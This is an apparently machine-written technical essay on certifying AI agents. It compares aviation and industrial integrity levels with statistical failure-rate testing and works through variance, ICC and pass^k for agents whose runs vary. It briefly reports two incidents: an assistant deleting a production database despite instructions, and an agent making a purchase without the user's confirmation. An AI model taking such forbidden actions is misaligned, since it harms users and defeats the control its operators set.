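# Random failures in AI agents and the case for process-based software integrity levels

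## Background: integrity levels, two kinds of failure, and agents that vary between runs

Safety standards for aircraft and industrial plants assign software an integrity level based on the harm its failure could cause. The level determines what developers must specify, review, test and document, and how much of the checking must be done by people outside the team. Flight control software needs all of this work, while cabin entertainment software needs almost none. The level does not limit how often the software may fail.

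AI agents somewhat complicate that arrangement. A language-model agent can complete a task in the morning and fail the same task in the afternoon, even though nobody has changed its code. This is common in worn hardware but rare in ordinary software. Engineers have long measured hardware failure rates, so one obvious approach is to measure agents the same way and approve them based on the results. How well this works depends on what the integrity levels govern and why an agent's results vary.

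### Aviation: levels A to E

Certifying an airliner starts with identifying its functions, such as flight control, navigation and fuel management, and asking what would happen if each one failed or did something unintended. The resulting state of the aircraft is called a *failure condition*. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to makers of large aircraft, sorts failure conditions into five classes of severity. The more severe the class, the lower the probability the FAA allows.

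The software's design assurance level (DAL) then depends on the worst failure condition it could lead to. The levels come from DO-178C, the industry guidance for airborne software, dated December 2011. Its predecessor, DO-178B, had the same five levels. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists only one change to their definitions, an added sentence on how to categorize severity.

| DAL | Failure condition the software could cause | Effect | Allowed probability of that condition, per flight hour | Objectives for the software (DO-178B) |
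|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | 65 |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | 57 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | 28 |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | None |

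The probabilities come from the FAA and are approximate, each given as an order of magnitude. The counts of objectives come from Rushby (2011), *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, a survey by a computer scientist at SRI International. An objective is something the developers must show they have achieved, such as tracing every requirement to its code and tests. For some objectives, people independent of the development team must do the work.

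Each catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft, such as the loss of all control in pitch, may occur at most once per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This limit applies to the aircraft and is not a target that level A software must meet. British regulators derived it from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all system failures together to cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

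Rushby derives the same figure in a second way, and neither calculation involves software. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If the aircraft type has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and none is to occur in the life of the fleet, the probability of each must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA also reserves the number for contributors to a hazard that are "statistically controllable", generally does not allow a single failure to lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and says its probabilities are not accident-rate goals. Authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. Good work on AI agents can blur the difference between an error and a failure condition. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026)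 cite an FAA target of "one catastrophic error per billion flight hours". The FAA uses "error" to mean a mistake, for instance in a design, and applies the limit to a failure condition.

### Industry: SIL 1 to 4

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, grades *safety functions*, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. Each function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding, and each level corresponds to a band of failure probabilities.

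Which band applies depends on how often the plant calls on the function. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the dividing line at one demand per year. For functions called on at most once a year, engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the function fails when the plant calls on it. For functions that work more often or continuously, they use the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The low-demand figures below come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), and the hourly ones from a wall chart by the instrument maker PR electronics.

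| SIL | Low demand: average pfd | Factor by which the function cuts the risk | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose the pressure in the vessel would become dangerous once in five years. A SIL 2 shutdown with a pfd of 1 in 200 leaves, on average, one unprotected event in a thousand years. (Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as a probability below 10⁻⁵, which is ten times stricter than the band's upper limit.)

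The figures cover the entire function, from sensor through logic to valve, and the calculations behind them usually count hardware failures. Software in the function inherits its SIL, which sets how rigorously the software must be developed, much as in aviation.

The low-demand column is a misleading way to grade an agent, even though a failure probability per demand resembles a failure rate per task. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day and fails on one in 10,000, a rate at the border of SIL 3 and SIL 4, would fail about once every ten days.

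### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

Both schemes rest on a distinction between two kinds of failure. A *random hardware failure* comes from physical wear or damage. Nobody can predict when a given relay will stick, but an engineer can test a thousand relays, count the failures and estimate the rate. A *systematic failure* comes from a flaw in requirements, design, training or configuration, and can recur until someone removes the flaw. According to *Introduction to DO-178C*, by the avionics verification company Rapita Systems, there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so aviation relies on development processes that find and remove them.

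The difference between the two kinds of failure matters for backups. If two units wear out independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a flight, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. This multiplication does not apply to two copies of one program, because they do not fail independently.

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, for this reason. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket carried two units that measured its attitude and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Both ran an alignment routine that was useful only before lift-off but continued for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement left over from Ariane 4. The routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which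 cannot hold anything above 32,767.

Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The number grew too large, the conversion failed, and the processor shut down because its specification required a shutdown after any such exception. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped one 72-millisecond data cycle later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It processed the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course and began to disintegrate.

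Neither unit was physically faulty. The board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of planning only for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to stop a broken unit and switch to its twin. A ground test with simulated signals from Ariane 5's trajectory would have exposed the flaw, but nobody ran one, and the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. The unit's good record on Ariane 4 had not revealed the flaw because that rocket's early trajectory produced much smaller values. Fixing the flaw meant changing the design, and the corrections in *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary, include switching the alignment routine off after lift-off and keeping the processor running after a fault.

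A systematic failure can still look random to someone who cannot foresee the conditions that trigger it. If an operator had flown many rockets with that software on varied trajectories, the losses would have been scattered irregularly among the successes, even though each trajectory would have given the same result every time.

### Why an agent's runs differ

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools. The model writes a request, for example to look up an order in a database, and ordinary software carries it out and appends the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text with its next request. This repeats until the task ends. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task.

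Because agents take actions, their failures can cause damage. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Part of the variation between runs is deliberate. For each token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same request should return the same text.

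In practice it often does not. The explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip and got results identical to the last bit, which counts against the common theory that the unpredictable timing of parallel processors is to blame.

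The lab traced the cause to server traffic. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and all later text builds on that token.

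*The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the lab's work, reports that 1,000 identical requests to an open model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on an open-source program for serving models, reports that such a fix slowed the program by about 34 percent on average, compared with 61.5 percent for the lab's own version. Users of that program can also set a fixed random seed for each request, which makes the random draw repeatable at higher temperatures too. An operator who controls the servers can thus remove most of the model's own randomness by accepting slower responses, but wrong answers will then repeat as well.

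An agent's inputs and surroundings can change even if its model is fully repeatable. Tools time out or return garbled replies. A database returns its fields in a new order or its dates in a new format. One customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues score *robustness*, or stable performance when conditions change, separately from *consistency*, or sameness under identical conditions. This distinction is useful here because ordinary software also faces changing inputs, and one such change destroyed Ariane 5. The new problem with agents is that they can also vary when the task and its surroundings stay the same.

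Small chances of variation add up over a long run. If each step of a 30-step run had a 2 percent chance of taking an unusual turn, about 45 percent of runs would take at least one, though many of those might still succeed. Across 15 models released over two years, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability, which they define to include consistency and robustness, improved much less than accuracy.

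An average success rate does not show which kind of failure an agent has. Two agents could each succeed on 90 percent of runs over a hundred tasks, with one failing the same ten tasks every time and the other failing every task about one time in ten. The first agent has *repeating failures*, which occur on every or nearly every run of a task. The second has *varying failures*, which occur on some runs of a task and not on others.

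### The inversion claim and three answers to it

The *inversion claim* is that measured failure rates should replace the development process as the basis for approving agents. Standards grade the process, the argument goes, because ordinary software fails systematically and testing cannot measure very low failure rates. Agents fail at random, so an evaluator can run an agent many times, count the failures and state a rate with a known confidence, as engineers do for relays. On this view, the old reason for relying on process no longer applies.

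Suppose an online shop is deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds. Under *statistical acceptance*, the shop would test the agent on tasks drawn in the same proportions as customers bring them, known as the agent's *operational profile*. It would approve the agent if the results showed, with stated confidence, a failure rate below a limit.

Under *process rigor*, the shop would first grade the agent by how much harm a wrong refund could do. Whatever the agent's measured failure rate, the shop would then ask for evidence that the developers had done the work required at that grade: written requirements, verification against them, review by people outside the team, and control over every change to the model, its instructions and its tools.

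A *hybrid* approach bases approval on both kinds of evidence. The shop would then have to decide which failures the test runs provide evidence about, which ones only the development work can address, and what to do when the test results are good but the development record is poor.

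## Why software levels prescribe process instead of a failure rate

Engineers give two explanations for why a software level prescribes work rather than a maximum failure rate. The conceptual explanation is that software does not wear out, so a program is either right or wrong and has no failure rate to limit. The practical explanation is that software may have a failure rate, but the rates aviation needs are too low for any feasible test to demonstrate. People often conflate the two, including in the inversion claim. Random failures in an agent have some bearing on the conceptual explanation but none on the practical one, which depends on how rare failures must be.

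### What the standards give as their reason

The committee that wrote DO-178B hoped to set numerical requirements based on the estimated probability of errors in software that has already passed verification. It examined techniques for making these estimates and concluded that they did not yield "results in which confidence can be placed to the level required", so it settled on process instead. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) quotes the committee's account.

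DO-178C kept that position nineteen years later. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the software safety specialists Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote its warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". An engineer combining the failure rates of an aircraft's relays and pumps therefore cannot treat "level A" as a failure rate for the software. DO-178C also offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, such as the structure of the code or the rate at which testers find defects, because the committee had no confidence in the results. The committees objected to the estimates, but did not deny in these passages that software can have a failure probability.

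The FAA guidance that sorts failure conditions by severity gives another reason, which is that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. Engineers traditionally caught design mistakes by exhaustive testing and direct inspection, and for simple systems they still can. In a complex system, either nobody can determine all the possible states or there would be too many tests to run. Makers may then turn to *development assurance*, which is planned work that gives adequate confidence that errors in requirements, design and implementation have been found and corrected. In reply to a comment from Airbus, the European aviation regulator, EASA, said that for development errors it translates an objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process.

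Critics have long objected to prescribing process instead of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, read DO-178B as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, falling back on "some other, insufficient method of certification". In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they noted that some people had called this reading a caricature, and that others had used their arithmetic to defend DO-178B. Both camps accept that testing cannot demonstrate such low failure rates, but they disagree about whether good development work makes up for that.

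By contrast, Daniels and Tudor report that IEC 61508, the industrial standard, recommends statistical testing of software and lists in an annex how much failure-free operation would support each SIL. The standard therefore treats software failure probabilities as meaningful, yet it still prescribes development work at all four levels. This makes it harder to argue that standards prescribe process only because software has no failure rate.

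### How long a test would take

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what the practical explanation means in hours. They start by treating the program as a black box: testers feed it inputs and check its outputs without looking inside. If every input has the same small probability *p* of producing a failure, the number of failures in *n* inputs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The probability of at least one failure is

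1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A flight control program may read its inputs ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. For the probability of a failure on that flight to be at most 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure on each reading, *p*, can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in ten hours will run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. If testers run *n* copies side by side, replace any that fail, and stop after *r* failures, the expected length of the test is

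test time = 10¹⁰ hours × *r* ÷ *n*

Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years. Ten copies would take 114,000 years, and ten thousand would take 114 years. A test that stops at the first failure also has a large chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one, so a convincing test would take even longer.

A clean record helps no more than a record with one failure in it. Suppose a program has run for *t₀* hours without failing, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that its chance of running another *t* hours without failing is *t₀* ÷ (*t₀* + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, the program has an even chance of getting through the next thousand, and about one chance in a million of getting through the next billion. An assessor who started with a strong belief that the program is reliable would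 calculate better odds, but those odds would come mostly from the belief and little from the test.

Some of this is out of date. Butler and Finelli assumed that budgets would rarely allow tests on more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant computer. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that fast, cheap machines had made very long simulated tests feasible. A million simulated copies could complete 10¹⁰ hours of testing in about fourteen months. But such a test needs a simulated environment that behaves like the real one and an *oracle*, a way of deciding whether each output is correct. If the oracle can't detect some kind of failure, those failures go uncounted, however many copies run. Littlewood and Strigini therefore expect that once enough hours of testing are possible, doubts about the test equipment will limit what anyone can claim.

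The time also depends on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for one failure in a system with the same 10⁻⁹ requirement over ten hours, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
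| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

The system that acts once a month needs so little testing because each action is allowed a much higher probability of failure. Butler and Finelli thought these figures optimistic, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must still check the answers. They excluded such systems because their subject was real-time control. Agents are mostly slow systems too. Their tasks arrive minutes or hours apart, and their runs take far longer than a tenth of a second.

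### Why a record of fixed bugs does not shorten the test

Developers typically run a program until it fails, fix the bug and run it again, and the time between failures usually grows. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to that trend and estimates the failure rate of the latest version without a new test. If engineers could extend the curve far enough, they might be able to show that a program had reached the required rate after a modest amount of debugging.

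Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. The first program failed on 98 percent of inputs after one bug was removed and on 0.08 percent after six were removed. On average, each fix cut the failure probability by a factor of about four. If that continued, the developers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years of testing at a tenth of a second per input. For the other programs, the time ranged from tens of thousands of years to 680,000.

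In general, the last bug that must be removed is nearly as rare as the failures the requirement permits, so finding it takes nearly as long as testing for the requirement directly. For the first program, the model cuts the 1.14 million years of testing by a factor of about three. Even that reduction assumes the trend holds for another eleven orders of magnitude, where nobody has any data.

Littlewood found the same diminishing returns at much lower levels of reliability. In one command and control system, the average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and fixing, and 1,054 seconds after 74,364. Nearly twelve times the testing produced less than a fourfold improvement. Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only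 about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood has a more serious objection for safety-critical work, which holds at any target rate. A fix can introduce a new fault, and the earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. He recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the last fix. The same objection applies to developers who rewrite an agent's instructions after every bad run and then point to the improving trend.

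### Random inputs and fixed faults

All these calculations assume that a deterministic program fails with some probability, which contradicts the conceptual explanation. Butler and Finelli accept that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that to this extent its reliability is meaningless. But they argue that a program in use receives its inputs from an unpredictable world, so its wrong answers come at unpredictable times.

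Littlewood thinks the usual contrast between random and systematic failures is misleading, because "systematic" describes only the *fault mechanism*, the way a fault turns into a failure. That mechanism is fixed, but the *failure process*, the sequence of failures that users see over time, is unpredictable because nobody knows when the next input that triggers the fault will arrive. He argues that this uncertainty calls for probabilities, just as uncertainty about when a relay will fail does.

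A conventional refund program might miscalculate every order paid partly with a gift card. It always gives the same result for the same order. But if one request in a hundred involves such an order, a tester who picks requests at random will still see a failure about once in a hundred picks, and can't predict which pick will fail.

*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) models a program's past executions as balls in an urn, one ball per execution. Each ball is labelled with the input the program received, and is white if the output matched the specification and black if it did not. Drawing a ball at random, noting its colour and putting it back is a random trial with a fixed chance of failure, even though the colour of each ball never changes. The model requires that the program start every execution in the same state and that someone correctly identify every failure.

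Ladkin also considers programs that contain a random step. An analyst can treat everything after that step as several programs, one for each way the step might turn out, and weight them by how likely each outcome is. With many random steps the combinations multiply until nobody can work them out, and an agent makes such a step for every token it produces. A tester who counts only successes and failures can skip that analysis, though. If *f(i)* is the share of task *i* in the operational profile and *q(i)* is the chance of failing on that task, the overall failure probability is

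*p* = Σ *f(i)* × *q(i)*

For a deterministic program that restarts in the same state, each *q(i)* is either 0 or 1. The refund program has *q* = 1 for gift card orders, which make up 1 percent of requests, and *q* = 0 for everything else, so *p* is 0.01. An agent that fails on 1 percent of its runs regardless of the request also has a *p* of 0.01. If a tester draws a fresh request from the profile for each run, both systems' failures follow the same binomial distribution, and measuring the failure rate takes the same number of runs. To tell the two apart, the tester would have to give each one the same request repeatedly.

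Daniels and Tudor reject this way of modelling software. They accept that each run either succeeds or fails, but dispute that the chance of success stays the same from one run to the next. Most programs keep data from earlier runs, and that data can build up until it causes a failure. The program's environment also changes, often in ways that nobody has listed. They give examples of programs that would work perfectly until a particular run or date and then fail. They also doubt that a million copies running for an hour are equivalent to one copy running for a million hours, since the short runs give no assurance that the program will last even two hours. They think the assumption of a constant chance of success may hold for something like a safety interlock that consists of pure logic and stores nothing, but that elsewhere it leads to overconfidence.

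The two sides disagree somewhat less than they seem to. Ladkin, answering a similar objection, points out that a program may use any amount of memory, provided that it starts each run from the same state. So whether past runs affect the next one depends on the system. An agent that begins every task with fresh text comes fairly close to meeting Ladkin's condition, but one that keeps notes between tasks, or works on a database that its earlier runs have altered, does not.

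Butler and Finelli had already pointed out in a footnote that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers would have to estimate it separately for every moment of interest, which would take even more testing. If Daniels and Tudor are right about how often the chance changes, measured rates are harder to obtain and easier to misread than their supporters suppose. That is a strong practical objection to many reliability figures, but it gives little support to the idea that software has no failure probability.

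Daniels and Tudor defend process by pointing to its record. They report that, with some 27,000 commercial jets in service and nearly thirty years of DO-178B and its successor, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software failed to implement its requirements correctly. (In several accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements specified and the requirements were unsafe.) The record is impressive, but their argument relies on counting failures over years of operation, and they distrust that kind of inference when it is made about a single product. They could reply that their evidence is less fragile because it covers many programs and environments, but it is still hard to argue that a process works without counting failures at some point.

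### The inversion claim, premise by premise

The DO-178B committee prescribed process because it lacked confidence in estimates of software failure rates, and the FAA cites the impossibility of exhaustive testing. The inversion claim assumes a different reason, that standards prescribe process because ordinary software fails systematically. Some engineers do reason that way, and Daniels and Tudor come close when they write that the reliability of a software component is either 1 or 0. Agents that fail at random weaken this popular explanation, but not the case for process, which doesn't rest on determinism alone.

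Under Littlewood's distinction, ordinary software in use already has a failure probability, and testers can estimate it when it is high enough. A measurable failure rate is therefore not much of a difference between agents and ordinary software. Littlewood also notes that some software failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on conditions such as what other programs on the same computer are doing, and he takes this as another reason to use probabilities for design faults. An agent whose answer changes with the load on a shared server is a more extreme case of a problem that reliability engineers already knew.

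The claim also uses the practical explanation, that testing cannot measure very low failure rates. This explanation is sound, but it doesn't depend on randomness. Butler and Finelli's formula contains only the required rate, the number of copies and the number of failures to wait for. Suppose an agent takes five minutes and ten cents per run. If it fails once in 1,000 runs, testers can expect to see a failure after about 83 hours of running time, at a cost of $100. If it fails once in a billion runs, they can expect to need 9,500 years of running time and $100 million, and a person or program has to judge a billion results. A deterministic program with the same speed and price would take as much time and money to test at either failure rate.

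So whether testing is feasible depends on the target failure rate, which an operator can partly control. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers have to use separate protection to achieve any further reliability the plant needs. The online shop could do something similar by capping the refunds that its agent may issue without approval, which would make a higher failure rate tolerable and testing feasible.

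Hardware practice does not support dropping the development process once a failure rate can be measured. Engineers measure how often electronic parts fail physically, but the FAA also lists guidance on development assurance for airborne electronic hardware, because a circuit made of parts with well-measured failure rates can still contain design errors. In its answer to Airbus, EASA wrote that applicants must address random failures as well as errors in development, manufacturing, installation and maintenance. Littlewood and Strigini add that certifiers traditionally included only physical failures in their calculations, which was reasonable while designs were simple enough to be almost certainly correct.

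Pilots may be a closer comparison for agents than relays are. A pilot can fail today at a task that went perfectly yesterday, yet the FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. Instead, it asks aircraft makers to consult pilots and human factors specialists, and to check that a crew will recognise each warning and has a reasonable prospect of acting in time. If the crew could not be expected to cope, the maker must change the task or the system. Unlike with pilots, testers can run the same agent thousands of times, which makes it much more practical to measure modest failure rates.

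The inversion claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Where the tolerable failure rate is not extremely low, measurement is a realistic source of evidence for an agent. This was already true of ordinary software, and people had drawn the same conclusion from it. Daniels and Tudor describe strong industry lobbying to let safety-critical systems use software that was not developed to any standard, provided that it has a long enough service history.

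### Why the low levels prescribe process too

The infeasibility of testing cannot be the only reason for prescribing process, because DO-178B also prescribes it at levels where testing looks feasible. It sets objectives at level D, and nearly as many at level C as at level A. The FAA allows a minor failure condition at most once in 1,000 hours. If ten copies of a system that failed at that rate ran side by side, the first failure would come after about four days on average. For a major condition, limited to once in 100,000 hours, a hundred copies would need about six weeks. (These limits apply to conditions of the aircraft, so they give only a sense of scale for the software.) Butler and Finelli call testing infeasible only for "ultrareliable" systems, with failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour.

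Cost is probably one reason software levels prescribe process instead of a failure rate. The FAA does not require a numerical analysis for minor failure conditions, because it considers that current aircraft meet the limit through commonly accepted industry practice. For major conditions, it may accept engineering judgment and experience with similar systems. At these levels, ordinary good practice is cheaper than a formal test, and mistakes do limited harm.

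Measuring a failure rate also depends on some of the work a process supplies. In Ladkin's urn, a black ball represents an output that differed from the specification, so someone has to write the specification before anyone can count failures. The count applies only to one version of the program in one environment. Littlewood notes that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change, unless the developers can justify keeping the old data. Without change control, nobody can be sure that the program in service is the one that passed the test.

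Measuring a failure rate, however accurately, also does not remove the faults that cause the failures. The FAA defines development assurance by its aim of finding and correcting errors, which makes sense at every level, whether or not anyone can measure how often the errors cause problems. A refund program that fails on 1 percent of requests might meet a 2 percent limit while failing for every customer who paid with a gift card. A reviewer who compared the code with a written rule for gift cards could find the fault before it affected any customer.

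Aviation rules leave room for other kinds of evidence. The FAA's outline of DO-178C lists exhaustive input testing, software reliability models and product service history as alternative methods, although the committee declined to give guidance on the models. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) describes the DO-178 route as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. A manufacturer could in principle propose to support software at the lower levels mainly with measured failures, but it would have to convince the agency that the result was as safe as software developed in the usual way.

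## How to tell failures that vary between runs from failures that repeat

A tester can run each request several times to find out whether an agent's failures vary between runs or repeat. The difference affects how much the tester can learn about the failure rate from a set of test runs, and whether the operator can predict which requests will go wrong.

### Variation within tasks and between tasks

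As before, *q(i)* is the agent's chance of failing on task *i*, and *p* is its overall failure rate. Which task arrives is random, and so is whether the agent fails on it. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses this model, but with chances of success, 1 − *q(i)*.

Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. The variance of these scores is *p*(1 − *p*), and it splits into two parts:

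*p*(1 − *p*) = average of *q(i)*(1 − *q(i)*) + variance of *q(i)*

This follows because the average of *q(i)*(1 − *q(i)*) is *p* minus the average of *q(i)*², and the variance of *q(i)* is the average of *q(i)*² minus *p*². Adding the two cancels the average of *q(i)*² and leaves *p* − *p*².

The average of *q(i)*(1 − *q(i)*) is the variation within tasks, or how much results differ when the agent repeats one task. It is zero for a deterministic program that starts every run in the same state. The variance of *q(i)* is the variation between tasks. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the total that lies between tasks:

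ICC = variance of *q(i)* ÷ *p*(1 − *p*)

An ICC of 0 means that every task is equally risky. An ICC of 1 means that each task always goes the same way.

### A 5 percent failure rate in three forms

Suppose the online shop is considering three agents, each of which gets 5 percent of refund requests wrong. Agent A fails on 5 percent of its runs, whatever the request. Agent B fails every time a request involves a gift card, as 5 percent of requests do. Agent C misreads the rule on return deadlines in 40 percent of the runs where the rule matters, which is one request in eight (0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05). The shop tests each agent on 200 random requests and runs each request five times.

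| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation within tasks | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0300 |
| Variation between tasks | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0175 |
| ICC | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Standard error of the measured failure rate | 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Number of independent runs that would be equally informative | 1,000 | 200 | about 400 |
| Chance that eight runs of one random request all succeed | 66% | 95% | 88% |
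| Chance that eight different random requests, run once each, all succeed | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Requests expected to fail never / sometimes / on all five runs | 155 / 45 / 0 | 190 / 0 / 10 | 177 / 23 / 0 |

The standard error is the typical gap between the measured failure rate and the true one. For *M* tasks with *n* runs each, Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives

standard error = √[ *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*M* × *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC) ]

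The standard error for agent A is √(0.0475 ÷ 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points. For agent B, it is √(0.0475 ÷ 200), or 1.5 points. Once agent B has failed on a gift card request, four more runs of that request add no information, so its 1,000 runs give only as much information as 200. The shop could get a standard error of 0.7 points for all three agents by running 1,000 different requests once each, but without repeated runs it could not tell the agents apart.

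Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make a test look much more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks with widely differing success rates. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as independent gave 2.5. Adding more runs of each task kept shrinking the incorrect figure, while the correct one stayed high because there were still only 20 tasks.

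A score can also be stable without being accurate. If the shop tested agent B again on the same 200 requests, it would get the same result, even though it might be 1.5 points from the true rate. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) has data on a small coding model that attempted 128 tasks in two sessions, with four runs per task in each. The model succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. Variation within tasks made up 34 percent of the total, which implies an ICC of about 0.66. Chance would move the score by about 1.0 point when the same tasks are run again, compared with 1.75 points if all 512 runs were independent. The formula above gives a standard error of about 3 points for new tasks from the same source.

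The 1.0-point figure is right for judging whether a new version of the agent does better on these tasks. Approval depends on how often the agent will fail in service, and the 3-point figure is the right one for estimating that. Even the variation on fixed tasks can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

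The ICC depends on both the agent and the set of tasks. The shop could raise it by adding requests that every agent gets right and others that every agent gets wrong, so it can learn little about its own agent from an ICC measured on a public benchmark.

### Estimating the split from a few runs

The simplest check is to count how many times the agent failed on each task, as in the last row of the table. A few runs can mislead, though. If agent C misreads a request 40 percent of the time, it will still pass all five runs about 8 percent of the time, and an agent with a 90 percent chance of failing a task will fail all five runs 59 percent of the time.

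When each task is run only a few times, chance also makes tasks look more different than they are. Agent A has the same failure rate on every task, but over five runs most tasks will show no failures and some will show one or two. Computing the ICC directly from these observed rates would give about 0.2 instead of 0. The usual correction is to estimate the variance within tasks, divide it by the number of runs per task, and subtract the result from the variance of the observed rates.

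Many studies report pass^k instead, the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* runs of the same task, averaged over tasks:

pass^k = average of (1 − *q(i)*)ᵏ

The counterpart of pass^k, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives the correct pass^k only if the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. For both agents A and B, this shortcut gives 0.95⁸, or 66 percent, but the true pass^8 for agent B is 95 percent.

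Even for a single task, raising the observed success rate to the power *k* gives an estimate that is too high on average. The unbiased estimate for a task with *c* successes in *n* runs is

(number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs)

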